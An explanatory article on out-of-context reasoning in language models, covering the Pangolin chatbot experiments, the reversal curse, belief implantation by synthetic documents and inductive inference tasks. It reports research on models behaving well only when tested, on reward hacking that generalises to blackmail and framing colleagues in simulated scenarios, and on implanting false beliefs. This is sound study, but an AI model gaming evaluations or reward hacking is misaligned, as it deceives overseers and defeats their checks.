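# Out-of-context reasoning: how knowledge stored in a language model's weights guides its behavior

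## What out-of-context reasoning is

Out-of-context reasoning is a language model's use of information it saw only in training to reach a conclusion that its prompt doesn't state. The standard example comes from *Taken out of context* (2023), by Berglund, Stickland and colleagues. They trained existing language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, on documents stating that a fictional chatbot, Pangolin, answers in German, and on separate documents stating that a fictional company, Latent AI, makes Pangolin. They then asked each model how Latent AI's assistant would reply to a question about the weather. The prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German. Some of the models replied in German, though not reliably, and to do so they had to combine the two statements from training.

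### Weights, activations and context

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The network turns each input token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass, so a reply of a hundred tokens takes about a hundred forward passes.

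The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. They store everything the model has learned permanently, and after training they stay the same for every prompt. The activations are the temporary values that the network computes from a particular prompt.

During training, a program feeds the network a passage, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next, and slightly adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. Pretraining does this over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller dataset, such as a set of documents about invented chatbots. After fine-tuning, the model can't look up the sentence about Pangolin, which remains only as a change in the weights. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt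 (2024) describe this as a communication problem in which fine-tuning is the sender, the change in the weights is the channel, and the later forward pass is the receiver, which has to decode the right answer from the new weights.

The context is the text that the model can read when it answers: the question, any instructions before it, and whatever the model has written so far. The model's own writing can make a large difference. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the example question "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born?" A model may first write that Swift was born in 1989, then that Camilo José Cela won the prize that year, and then give the answer. Writing out steps like this is called chain of thought. Once the model has written the year, it is part of the context, and later forward passes can use it. A model that answers "Camilo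 José Cela" immediately has to reach the answer without the year in its context.

### Three routes to the same reply

A German reply alone is weak evidence of out-of-context reasoning. Berglund and colleagues describe three situations in which a model produces exactly the same German output. In one, the prompt contains an instruction to answer in German and the model follows it; fine-tuning taught it nothing about Latent AI. In another, the prompt contains no instruction, but the fine-tuning data included that exact prompt and reply, and the model repeats what it memorized. Only the Pangolin case requires out-of-context reasoning. The document that mentions German shares no keywords with the prompt, so the model can't find it by matching words. The model has to connect Latent AI to Pangolin and Pangolin to German, and then answer the question in German.

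An experimenter can rule out the instruction by reading the prompt, but memorization is harder to exclude. Berglund and colleagues invented the company and the chatbots so that pretraining could not have covered them, and kept examples of the tested behavior out of the fine-tuning data. They had another language model write the many rephrasings of each description, then checked these by hand for stray examples. Real facts don't allow this control. Some web page may well list Nobel laureates next to the birth years of pop stars, and Evans concedes that researchers often do not know for sure whether a model reasoned or remembered. Researchers usually address this by picking questions whose answers nobody is likely to have written down. Invented facts give a cleaner test, but the training sets are small and artificial, and look little like the text from which models learn most of what they know.

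### How the definition developed

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2023) were the first to use the phrase "out-of-context", in the workshop paper *Out-of-Context Meta-Learning in Large Language Models*. *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks*, a longer paper from October of that year by Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), explains the name. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". Some training documents were definitions, which stated that xyz is Cleopatra. Others were questions and answers about xyz, such as when xyz was born. Although definitions and questions never appeared in the same document, the models answered new questions about xyz better when training had included a correct definition. The researchers called this out-of-context learning because the definition was not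 in the context of the question, and to distinguish it from in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

The paper measures how far a model "internalizes" a statement, meaning that the model treats it as true when answering related questions. A model that has internalized "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would direct a traveler from London who wants to see the tower to Rome. The paper doesn't formally define internalizing and lists this among its limitations. The test requires little reasoning, since the definition and the question share the string "xyz" and a single step connects them, but it excludes any case where the definition is in the prompt.

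Berglund and colleagues adopted the term and added a stricter requirement. Let *x* be a prompt and *d* a training document, related in a way that only a sophisticated understanding of both would reveal. A model *M* does "sophisticated out-of-context reasoning" if *d* influences its output *M(x)*, meaning that the model would have answered differently if it had been trained on neither *d* nor any other document with the same information. For example, suppose *d* is a paper that describes a dataset and *x* is an unlabeled item from that dataset. A model that uses the paper's description to guess the label meets the definition.

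The example reflects a concern about safety testing. A model undergoing a test might recall papers about it, although nothing in the prompt refers to them, and behave well only for the test. The definition also excludes chain of thought because human overseers could read the written steps and notice. It excludes memorized examples and prompts that name the relevant document, too. But it depends heavily on the words "sophisticated" and "non-obvious", for which the paper gives no measure. The paper says only that human experts have the kind of understanding it means and that simple numerical representations of words do not fully capture it. It also acknowledges that essentially all reasoning by language models is out-of-context to some degree, because all of it relies on information from outside the prompt. And a document can influence an output without any process that should be called inference.

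Evans, the main writer of that paper, has since moved the emphasis from the document to the missing steps. Evans's 2026 primer defines out-of-context reasoning as a model reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning is not present in the context. The reasoning may be logical, as in the question about Taylor Swift, or probabilistic. This definition is easier to apply because anyone can read the context and see whether the steps are there. It excludes chain of thought, and also plain recall, such as naming the capital of France, which requires no real reasoning. It is wider than the earlier definition in another respect, because it includes arithmetic done in one go, such as 28 × (84 − (34 + (99 × 576))), where the prompt contains every number but not the working.

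Sums of that kind are little help in understanding how a fact from training comes to guide behavior. The relevant cases meet both conditions. In this stricter sense, out-of-context reasoning means inferring a conclusion from premises learned in training when neither those premises nor the reasoning steps appear in the context.

The field uses the term more loosely than this. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) attributes to Berglund and colleagues the idea that out-of-context reasoning is recalling specific training facts that are not in the context. By that definition, recalling the capital of France would count. Feng and colleagues reserve the term for generalizing from fine-tuned facts to their implications. For example, a model that learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo can then say which language people speak in his city. The survey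 *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related term, implicit reasoning, for any reasoning that happens inside a model without explicit steps, wherever the premises come from.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, also count false conclusions as out-of-context reasoning, so "reasoning" here doesn't imply that the inference is a good one. They fine-tuned five models on invented people, pairing a fact about each person with a second fact. Some pairings made sense, such as a city and its language, and others were arbitrary, such as a country and a programming language. After a handful of examples per pairing, the models extended both kinds to new people for whom they had seen only the first fact, though generally less accurately for the arbitrary ones. Huang and colleagues call the arbitrary extensions hallucination, which seems a little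 harsh, since a reader who knew only the training data might well make the same guess.

### During training or during the forward pass

If the reasoning steps are not in the text, either they happened elsewhere or they were unnecessary. Evans says they could have happened in the forward pass or during training.

Suppose first that the Pangolin inference happens in the forward pass. The weights then hold two separate associations, one from Latent AI to Pangolin and one from Pangolin to German. Given a prompt about Latent AI, earlier layers compute activations that represent Pangolin, and later layers use those to arrive at German, without the intermediate step being written out. Evans assumes something like this happens with the question about Taylor Swift. Feng and colleagues found components in one model, OLMo-7b, whose roles fit this sequence.

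The inference could instead happen during training. Over many updates, the weights come to link Latent AI's assistant directly with German, so the computation that answers the question need not involve Pangolin. Because the reply is the same German sentence either way, behavior alone cannot show whether the inference happened during training or when the question was asked, at least in a case this simple.

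Sometimes indirect evidence suggests when a model made an inference. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studies inductive out-of-context reasoning, in which a model infers a hidden fact from many training examples that don't state it individually. One model was trained only on distances between known cities and an unnamed "City 50337", and could afterwards say that the city was Paris. It might have recalled a batch of distances when asked and worked out the location then. The paper tests how plausible this is by putting up to 200 of each task's training documents directly into GPT-3.5's prompt and having it answer without chain of thought. On every task, the model did worse than it did after fine-tuning, and on the city task it essentially failed. Since it could not infer the city from distances in its prompt, it is unlikely to have done so from distances it first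 had to recall. The paper concludes that models probably learn the hidden value during fine-tuning.

The argument is good but not conclusive. Fine-tuning used far more examples than fit into the prompt (up to 32,000 in one task), and the researchers did not try to optimize the prompted version. However, increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 10 to 200 made little or no difference, which suggests that the number of examples was not the main problem. A model can also do part of the reasoning during training and part in the forward pass. For example, it might infer during training that City 50337 is Paris and then, when someone asks what people eat there, use the forward pass to recall what people eat in Paris.

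Krasheninnikov and colleagues faced the same choice between an explanation based on training and one based on retrieval. In their experiments, each definition carried one of two random tags. One tag marked reliable definitions, which agreed with the questions in the training data, and the other marked unreliable ones, which did not. When the models then trained on definitions of new strings, they internalized those with the reliable tag more, although the training data contained no questions about these strings. The training hypothesis is that training in small batches tends to favor weights for which the updates from different examples point in similar directions. After the first round of training, an update on a reliably tagged definition would then also improve the answers to related questions. The retrieval hypothesis is that the model stores both kinds of definition, in slightly different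 ways, and has learned to rely on the reliable kind when it answers.

The effect weakened as the authors enlarged the batches and effectively vanished when each update used all the data at once. This supports the training hypothesis, which depends on a bias that large batches remove. It does not refute the other hypothesis, and the authors note that the two are compatible, because one explains why training leads to the behavior and the other explains how the finished weights produce it.

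### Stored knowledge and knowledge in use

A model may fail to use a fact in an answer even when the fact is securely stored in its weights. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave two copies of a small model identical training on invented capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." One copy had earlier seen other capitals in five different phrasings, the other only as plain statements. Both completed the trained sentence almost perfectly. When the request took the form of a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the copy with the varied history was right 97.7 percent of the time and the other was never right. Jang, Kim and Lee then replaced a single activation state in the failing copy, the one just before the answer, with the state that the trained wording produces. Accuracy rose from zero to 96 percent without any change to the weights,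 which shows that the facts were already stored there.

This was recall without inference, but it shows that a momentary state can determine whether stored knowledge has any effect. The state is not necessarily the knowledge itself. A state taken from a request about one fact also helped the model retrieve other facts, even facts of another kind, so much of what the state contributes must concern how to answer rather than the answer itself.

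Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, call a fact active if a model can build new learning on it, and inert if the model can recall the fact but not build on it in a given task. They taught models arbitrary labels, such as "crab" for Paris and other European places, and tested whether the models gave the same label to Munich, which they had left out of the training. Success depended less on how well a model could recall which continent a place is in than on how easily a simple readout could extract the continent from the model's activations before the new training. Calling a fact active in this sense does not mean that it is present in the activations while the model computes a particular answer.

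Philosophers call a state in that other sense occurrent, or active, as opposed to dispositional. Out-of-context reasoning raises the question of whether the content of stored knowledge becomes an occurrent state somewhere in the forward pass when it guides an answer, or whether the weights can shape the output without any such state.

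## Acting on facts read only in training

In 2023, language models seldom acted on a description of a behavior if they had seen no examples of it. Berglund and colleagues measured how often they did, using seven fictitious chatbots, including Pangolin. The fine-tuning data described all seven but contained no examples of their responses. Aardvark gives the international calling code of whatever country the user names, Raccoon gives the antonym of an adjective, and Albatross answers every question wrongly. Of the other three, one picks out a name from the input, one labels the input's sentiment, and one replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest".

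### The chatbot experiments

In the easiest version, the prompt named the chatbot, so the model needed only one stored fact. The researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on 300 identical copies of each one-sentence description. They asked it 100 questions per chatbot and counted how often it behaved as described, such as by replying in German as Pangolin. Averaged over the seven tasks, it did so at most 6 percent of the time. The same model scored 2 percent before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task. The model scored worse after five passes through the data than after one.

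Real training text rarely repeats a sentence 300 times, but it often repeats a fact in different words. So the researchers had ChatGPT write 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17 percent. They also added descriptions of three extra chatbots along with examples of their behavior, hoping the model would learn that descriptions predict behavior. Paraphrases raised accuracy above the baseline even without these demonstrations, but demonstrations alone did not. With both, larger models did better than smaller ones in the GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA-1 families.

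The hardest version left the chatbot's name out of the prompt and used an alias such as "Latent's AI assistant" instead. No document mentioned both an alias and the task, so the model had to combine two documents. The best model, LLaMA-13B, averaged only 9 percent, which on its own could be noise, but results varied widely between tasks. With one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models replied in German to most of the test questions, which is hard to explain unless they had connected the two documents. Evans now lists the experiments among early work on weak models, and recent models are much better at combining stored facts.

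Berglund and colleagues also tested whether the models could state what each chatbot does, using 50 prompts absent from the training data. Given enough data, even the smallest GPT-3 model learned to do this about as well as the largest. Following the descriptions was harder, especially for small models.

Reciting a description is easier than acting on it, partly because reciting stays close to the training text. A model trained on many sentences linking Pangolin to German only has to produce "German" after "Pangolin". To act on the description, it has to reply in German when asked about the weather, even though that question looks nothing like the description. It also needs the relevant skill. A model may correctly infer that Aardvark gives calling codes and still be unable to produce the code for Zimbabwe. Small models did worse on these tasks even with the description in the prompt, so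 their low scores reflect a lack of skill as well as a failure to apply what they had read in training.

### Learning whom to trust and what pays

Training text contains contradictory claims. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues attributed descriptions of 60 chatbots to two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included a description with no source, which matched one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked GPT-3 about the remaining 20. When the unattributed descriptions had always matched TechNews, the model gave TechNews's version 98 percent of the time. When they had matched TechNews in three cases out of four, it did so 92 percent of the time. When they had matched each outlet equally often, the figure was 60 percent, close to chance.

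The model learned that TechNews was reliable from a pattern across many chatbots, although no document stated it. It then applied this to other chatbots, much as the models of Krasheninnikov and colleagues did with their tags. But the test only required it to recall a description. When the researchers tried to get models to act on the more reliable outlet's description, the results were inconclusive.

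Their last experiment asked whether a fact from reading could help a model find a reward. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's replies and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The researchers first fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-7B on the chatbot descriptions. Some copies got all of them, and the control copies got the same data without the descriptions of Pangolin. Every copy then had to write film reviews in response to an English prompt that did not mention German. The score for a reply *y* was

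R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · is_german(y)

where sentiment(y) runs from 0 to 1 according to how positive the review is, and is_german(y) is 1 for a German reply and 0 otherwise.

A reply in German earned ten times the reward of the most positive review, but a model has to write some German before training can reinforce it. The control copies did not learn to do this. Their reviews grew more positive, and their reward leveled off at 0.94. After 500 training steps, the copies trained on descriptions of Pangolin were replying in German 88 percent of the time, and their average reward reached 9.16. Presumably the descriptions made German replies likely enough to occur occasionally, and reinforcement then made them common. Afterwards these models tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so the descriptions no longer determined when the behavior appeared.

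### The reversal curse

Training a model on "A is B" does not teach it that "B is A". Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They invented celebrities and wrote 30 versions of a sentence about each one. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For others, the description always came first.

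GPT-3 learned the facts in the order it had read them. After training on sentences that put the description first, it gave the right name for a description 96.7 percent of the time. When the researchers gave it the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1 percent of the time. The opposite training order gave 50 percent in the trained direction and zero in reverse. (The 50 percent is partly an artifact of grading, since a description is harder to match word for word than a name.)

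A model that answers wrongly may still have learned a faint link, which would raise the probability of the right name without making it the most likely answer. The researchers therefore compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same dataset, and found no detectable difference. The models still didn't generalize when the researchers varied the training settings, enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents, or included other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders. Paraphrasing, which had worked for Pangolin, didn't help either, though the paraphrases always kept the order of the original sentence.

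GPT-4 could infer "B is A" when "A is B" was in the prompt. Models have trouble when the fact has to come from the weights, and this seems to affect real facts too. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities and then, for each parent it had named correctly, asked for the famous child. It named the parents 79 percent of the time and the child only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This comparison is less controlled, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and its later training may have led it to avoid discussing private individuals. But LLaMA-1 models, which had no such later training, showed the same asymmetry.

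The likely explanation is that these models are trained only to predict what comes next. A sentence that starts with Daphne Barrington's name trains the model to produce the film after the name, but not the name after the film. The weights then hold something closer to a one-way link from the first item to the second than to a fact the model can recall starting from either.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts come up rarely and a rare fact may never appear in both orders. To address this, they train on every text twice, the second time with the words in reverse order but with names and other chosen phrases left intact. Models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks.

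*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found little sign that models that overcome the reversal curse store a fact as a single unit. It studied two training methods that hide words in a sentence and have the model restore them, so that the model sometimes has to supply A from B. On the invented celebrities, the two methods reached 86 and 45 percent accuracy in the untrained direction, compared with close to zero for ordinary training. Both fell to zero when the researchers changed the training so that it never hid A, so the models could answer in reverse only if they had practiced producing A during training.

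Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations from which a model produces B given A with those from which it produces A given B. These should differ somewhat, since the model is about to write a different word in each case. But if both answers drew on one record, the activations should be closer together than those for two unrelated facts. Instead, they were far apart. In one of the two models, a simple classifier could not distinguish the difference in activations between a fact and its reverse from the difference between a fact and an unrelated one. The researchers conclude that the models probably store two separate records, but note that their classifier could have missed a more complicated relation.

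### Facts a model can recite but not use

Word order also determines whether a model can use a fact in its original direction. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so the researchers knew everything in the training data. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, one per sentence. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the other half.

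A model trained on one biography per person could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 percent of the new questions correctly. A model more than five times as large, trained on 1,350 passes through the biographies, also failed. Birth dates, which always came straight after the name in these biographies, were a partial exception at 33 percent. When the researchers gave each person five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6 percent.

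To find out why, they trained a simple classifier to read the facts from the model's activations at different points in a biography. In the model that had seen one biography per person, the classifier could hardly ever identify the employer until the word just before it, where accuracy jumped from about 2 percent to nearly 100. The model had tied the employer to everything that preceded it, including the person's name, birthday and degree, so a question that supplies only the name leaves out most of the cue. After training on the five varied biographies, the classifier could identify all six facts as soon as the name had appeared.

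This is probably much of the reason paraphrases helped with Pangolin, but sentence order also matters. Five reworded biographies with the sentences in a fixed order brought accuracy to 41 percent, while shuffling the same six sentences five times, without rewording them, brought it to 70 percent. When the facts around a name keep changing places, the name is the only cue that reliably predicts them.

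Not every fact needs to appear in several versions. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, the model also got much better at answering questions about the people whose biographies it had read in a single version. Variety seems to teach the model to attach facts to names in general. Mixing the questions into the original training, instead of saving them for later, also helped. With one biography per person, the model then scored 86.6 percent on people whose questions it had never seen.

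Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model trained on data without variety may never learn to extract what it has memorized, however long it is fine-tuned. Their evidence comes from small models and very regular text, which is limited support for such a strong claim. In an experiment by Jang, Kim and Lee, swapping one activation state brought back almost all the missing capitals. This suggests that a model sometimes stores an unusable fact well enough and lacks only the activation needed to retrieve it.

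### Implanting beliefs with synthetic documents

Since about 2025, researchers have put facts into models with a larger-scale version of the same method, called synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and papers as if some false claim were true, and the researchers fine-tune another model on them. They do this partly to test how models behave when they hold a particular belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, they used 40,000 such documents and as many ordinary web pages. One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the real figure is about 350°F.

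The models used most of these facts in a wide range of tasks. Slocum and colleagues asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Across the implanted facts, answers to such requests mostly fit the false claim better than the truth. The false premise came from the weights even when a model wrote out its reasoning, though those cases weren't out-of-context reasoning in the strict sense.

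The variety of the documents again affected how widely models used a fact. The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts had produced them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of one description. Paraphrases were enough for a model to state the false fact, and more variety made little difference to direct questions about it. But more variety made the model much more likely to use the fact in tasks that involved it only indirectly.

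A well-written prompt could also get a model to use a false fact widely, but prompted models often gave the fact up when told that their training had included something false and that they should answer from first principles. Models with an implanted fact mostly kept to it. The results were similar when a second model argued against the fact over four turns. Longer reasoning, at least up to about 1,200 tokens, did not help the models with implanted facts notice the error.

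Slocum and colleagues varied the documents' apparent authority by citing real institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the models learned the facts equally well. The source did matter in the TechNews experiment, where GPT-3 could compare TechNews's claims with unattributed descriptions of 40 chatbots and learn that TechNews was usually right. The synthetic documents all agreed with one another, whoever they cited, so the models could not learn from them which sources were reliable. Models learned the facts better when the documents were consistent with one another and stated the false fact clearly.

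### Which facts fail to take

Plausible falsehoods are the easiest to implant. Slocum and colleagues had the most trouble implanting claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law (it follows an inverse square law). The probability that the original model gave to the false answer predicted fairly well how firmly the belief would take hold, and did so better than the model's own rating of the claim's plausibility. More documents helped with the implausible claims, but did not make them as robust as the rest.

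A fact that a model has learned poorly can still guide some of its answers. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers showed it a text making the same claim and asked what was wrong with it, the model identified the law as false. Whether it "believes" the law therefore depends on the test. The correct law presumably remained in the weights throughout, and which law the model used depended on the request.

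Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of disbelief in the activations. A classifier trained to separate ordinary true statements from false ones labeled most of the implanted claims as true, except for the most blatant falsehoods. In a stricter test on a smaller model, they trained classifiers to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. This worked for most of the implanted falsehoods but not the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's training data ended. The researchers point out that a detectable difference is not necessarily disbelief. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the classifier may have picked up on that.

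*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) looked for disbelief more directly. It used the Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they make the model more likely to produce, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up while the model answered. In the original model, Qwen3-8B, a false fact in the prompt brought these words up. In a model trained on documents asserting a false fact, that fact no longer brought them up, but other false facts still did, so the model had not simply lost its ability to register falsehood.

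They then fine-tuned a single model on documents about thousands of different false facts, each time with the fact in a marked place in the prompt. On simple questions, the original model treated a new fact in that place as its own knowledge, without citing the prompt, 9 percent of the time. After training on 10,000 facts, the figure rose to 86 percent, and the lens no longer showed the words for falsehood. The result suggests that training can change how a model treats a claim without teaching it that particular claim, though this is not out-of-context reasoning because the fact is in the prompt. When a user pushed back, the effect was weaker than that of training on documents about the fact itself.

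Fine-tuning a finished chat model on synthetic documents to implant a fact can also make it treat unrelated fictions as real. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) call this reality drift in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. They asked Qwen3-14B whether various things were real or fictional and measured the probability it gave to "real". For Harry Potter, the probability rose from 1 percent to 55 percent after fine-tuning on documents about something else. Much of the drift seems to come from disturbing what the model learned when its developers turned it into an assistant. When the researchers instead trained the pretrained version on the same documents and added the resulting change in weights to the chat model, the probability was 25 percent. In a test with five false facts, this method implanted the facts slightly less strongly but avoided about three quarters of the drift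 on made-up entities.

All these tests measure what a model says or does with its existing weights. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether an implanted belief also affects what the model learns next. They studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test, for example by ending a program before any of the checks run. Models that learn to do this in training can become broadly misaligned, and may then try blackmail or frame a colleague in simulated office scenarios. Telling the model in a prompt during training that the hacking is acceptable largely prevents this misalignment. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by training on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws.

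By the usual measures, the model had adopted the belief. It described reward hacking favorably, defended it in debate and approved of its own hacks. But after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between reward hacking and misbehavior. When they instead used documents to create a new link between reward hacking and particular ethical views, models that learned to hack adopted those views.

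## Inferring a hidden fact from scattered training examples

In the experiments with Pangolin and with implanted beliefs, training documents stated the facts that the model later used. In inductive out-of-context reasoning, no document states the fact, so the model has to infer it from many documents. *Connecting the Dots* tests this with five tasks involving hidden cities, arithmetic functions, unnamed mixtures of functions, hidden binary variables and biased coins.

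### How the tasks work

All five tasks have the same structure. The researchers choose a hidden value *z*, such as the identity of a city, and a function φ_T generates training documents from it:

d₁, d₂, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z)

Each document depends on *z*, but none states it. Another function generates the test questions, Q ~ φ_E(z), whose right answers also depend on *z*. The test questions look different from the training documents, none of which appear in the prompt. For example, a model that has learned to give distances to a hidden city has to say which country the city is in. Getting better at distances is not enough for this, because the model also needs knowledge from pretraining, such as that Paris is in France.

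A model asked to name an unknown city may correctly answer Paris only because Paris is famous. For open-ended questions, the researchers therefore used as a baseline how likely the model was to give the same answer when they asked about a different hidden value.

### The hidden cities

The city task used Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, each replaced by a random code such as City 50337. For each one, the training data contained 5,045 questions and answers about its distance and direction from other places, nearly all of them known cities. The known cities were at least 2,000 km away, since a very short distance would nearly reveal the answer. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and then rounded it, so that the figures would not match any the model had memorized.

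The distance from one known city places the hidden city on a circle, and the distance from a second usually narrows this to two points. A model relying on distances alone therefore needs at least three documents, and more in practice because of the errors.

After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 estimated distances to new faraway cities with an average error of 283 km. It did worse on cities within 2,000 km, probably because it had never had to produce such short distances. When asked which city a code stood for, it gave the right name 56 percent of the time. When asked to pick a local food from five options, with the four wrong ones from neighboring countries, it gave the right food an average probability of 57 percent, though the training data mentioned neither food nor France.

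An instruction before every question explained that a GPS company used the codes for real cities, so the models only had to work out which city each code meant. They were also strongly biased toward famous places. When the hidden city was Ankara, they answered Istanbul, even when the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities. They could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The researchers chose five very well-known cities for this reason, so the 56 percent probably overstates how well GPT-3.5 would do with an arbitrary place.

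### Functions and hidden variables

In the function task, GPT-3.5 learned 19 simple functions, such as x + 14 and 3x + 2, under random six-letter names. Each training document was a short piece of Python code that applied one or more of them to whole numbers, followed by the output. No document defined a function. The results from *Connecting the Dots* are average probabilities of a correct answer:

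| Test | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Write the function's definition | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Choose its description in words | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Find an input that gives a stated output | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Apply one function to the output of another | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The model was trained only to go from input to output, but the researchers suggest that it could find an input from an output by drawing on what it already knew about inverting functions. That would distinguish this task from examples of the reversal curse, where no general rule leads from an invented film back to its invented director. Combining two functions was much harder. The models could not manage it without similar examples in training, so for this test alone the researchers included some, using eight of the other functions.

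Success varied oddly from one function to the next. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65 percent of the time but almost never x + 5, which they often defined as x + 2 or x + 3. They seem to have learned that this function adds a small number, but not which number. Familiarity with a function from pretraining can't fully explain the variation, since models in a separate experiment could define functions such as x + 883, which must be rare in pretraining text.

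A model's definition of a function may also disagree with its predictions. In the discussion of a post about the paper by Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, one of the researchers reported a correlation of only about 0.16 between how well each model predicted outputs for inputs outside the training range and how often it defined the same function correctly. One model computed 1.75x well for inputs within the training range, but its definitions included 2x, 3.5x and 1.5x.

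In the parity task, eight variables each had a hidden value of 0 or 1. Each training document gave only whether the sum of several variables was odd or even, which usually isn't enough to determine any one of them. Computer scientists have long studied this kind of inference as a hard learning problem. After 32,000 examples, GPT-3.5 assigned the correct value of a variable an average probability of 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It could also use the values in new code, for example to decide which of two words a program would print.

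In all these tasks, the hidden value has a name, and the model could store what it learns under that name. To test whether the model needs a name, the researchers built a task without one. Each document showed three inputs and outputs of one function, which was drawn at random from a hidden pair such as x − 1 and 3x. Nothing indicated that there were two functions. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. It did poorly at picking the two functions from a list of five, though better than the baseline, and it did better than chance at saying how many functions there were. A name therefore makes the task easier but is not essential. The model may still have tied what it learned to the format of the prompts.

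### Combining a hundred coin flips

The coin task gives the clearest evidence that models combine many documents. Each document recorded a single flip of one of four coins. Two were fair, one favored heads, and one favored tails. The biased coins landed on their favored side 70 percent of the time for half of the models and 80 percent of the time for the other half.

A single flip says very little about which of these is true. Heads is only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, times as likely from an 80 percent coin as from a 70 percent coin. Suppose both are equally likely beforehand and someone counts the heads in *n* flips, then guesses 0.8 if the count exceeds a cutoff. The expected counts are 0.7n and 0.8n, so a cutoff halfway between them is 0.05n away from each. The standard deviation of the count is about 0.43√n. For the guess to be right 90 percent of the time, the cutoff has to be about 1.28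 standard deviations from each expected count:

0.05n ≈ 1.28 × 0.43√n, which gives n ≈ 121

The exact calculation in *Connecting the Dots* gives 122 flips, or 200 for 95 percent confidence.

The training data contained 1,500 documents per coin. These repeated only 30 different texts, so a coin's bias showed only in how often each text appeared. When asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model favored 0.8, so half of them were wrong. But the models trained on the 0.8 coins favored it more strongly. The researchers could tell from the strength of this preference which coins a model had trained on for 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The answers must therefore have reflected many documents, although the evidence for this appears only when one compares models.

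It isn't surprising that the models learned how often each side came up, since they needed this to predict flips well. It is more surprising that this knowledge affected their answers to a question that looked nothing like the training data. The models also exaggerated the bias. For a coin that landed heads 80 percent of the time, they predicted heads more than 90 percent of the time, and the researchers do not know why.

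GPT-3.5 could usually tell which side a coin favored, and could bet accordingly, but it could not tell whether a coin was biased. GPT-4 could tell both. It also beat GPT-3.5 on the three other tasks the researchers gave both models. Both models are now old, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models can infer.

### A new inference or a new name for an old concept

One reader of the post by Treutlein and colleagues objected to the word "reasoning". The reader argued that GPT-3.5 could already represent a function like x − 176 before fine-tuning, since it could discuss that function when it appeared in a prompt. On this account, the function's random name at first weakly activates many such concepts. Each training step then strengthens the link to the concept that predicts the outputs, until the name reliably activates it. The model needs no new ability to define or invert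 the function, because it could already do both with any function it could represent. Researchers have since tested a version of this idea with steering vectors, which are fixed directions added to a model's activations.

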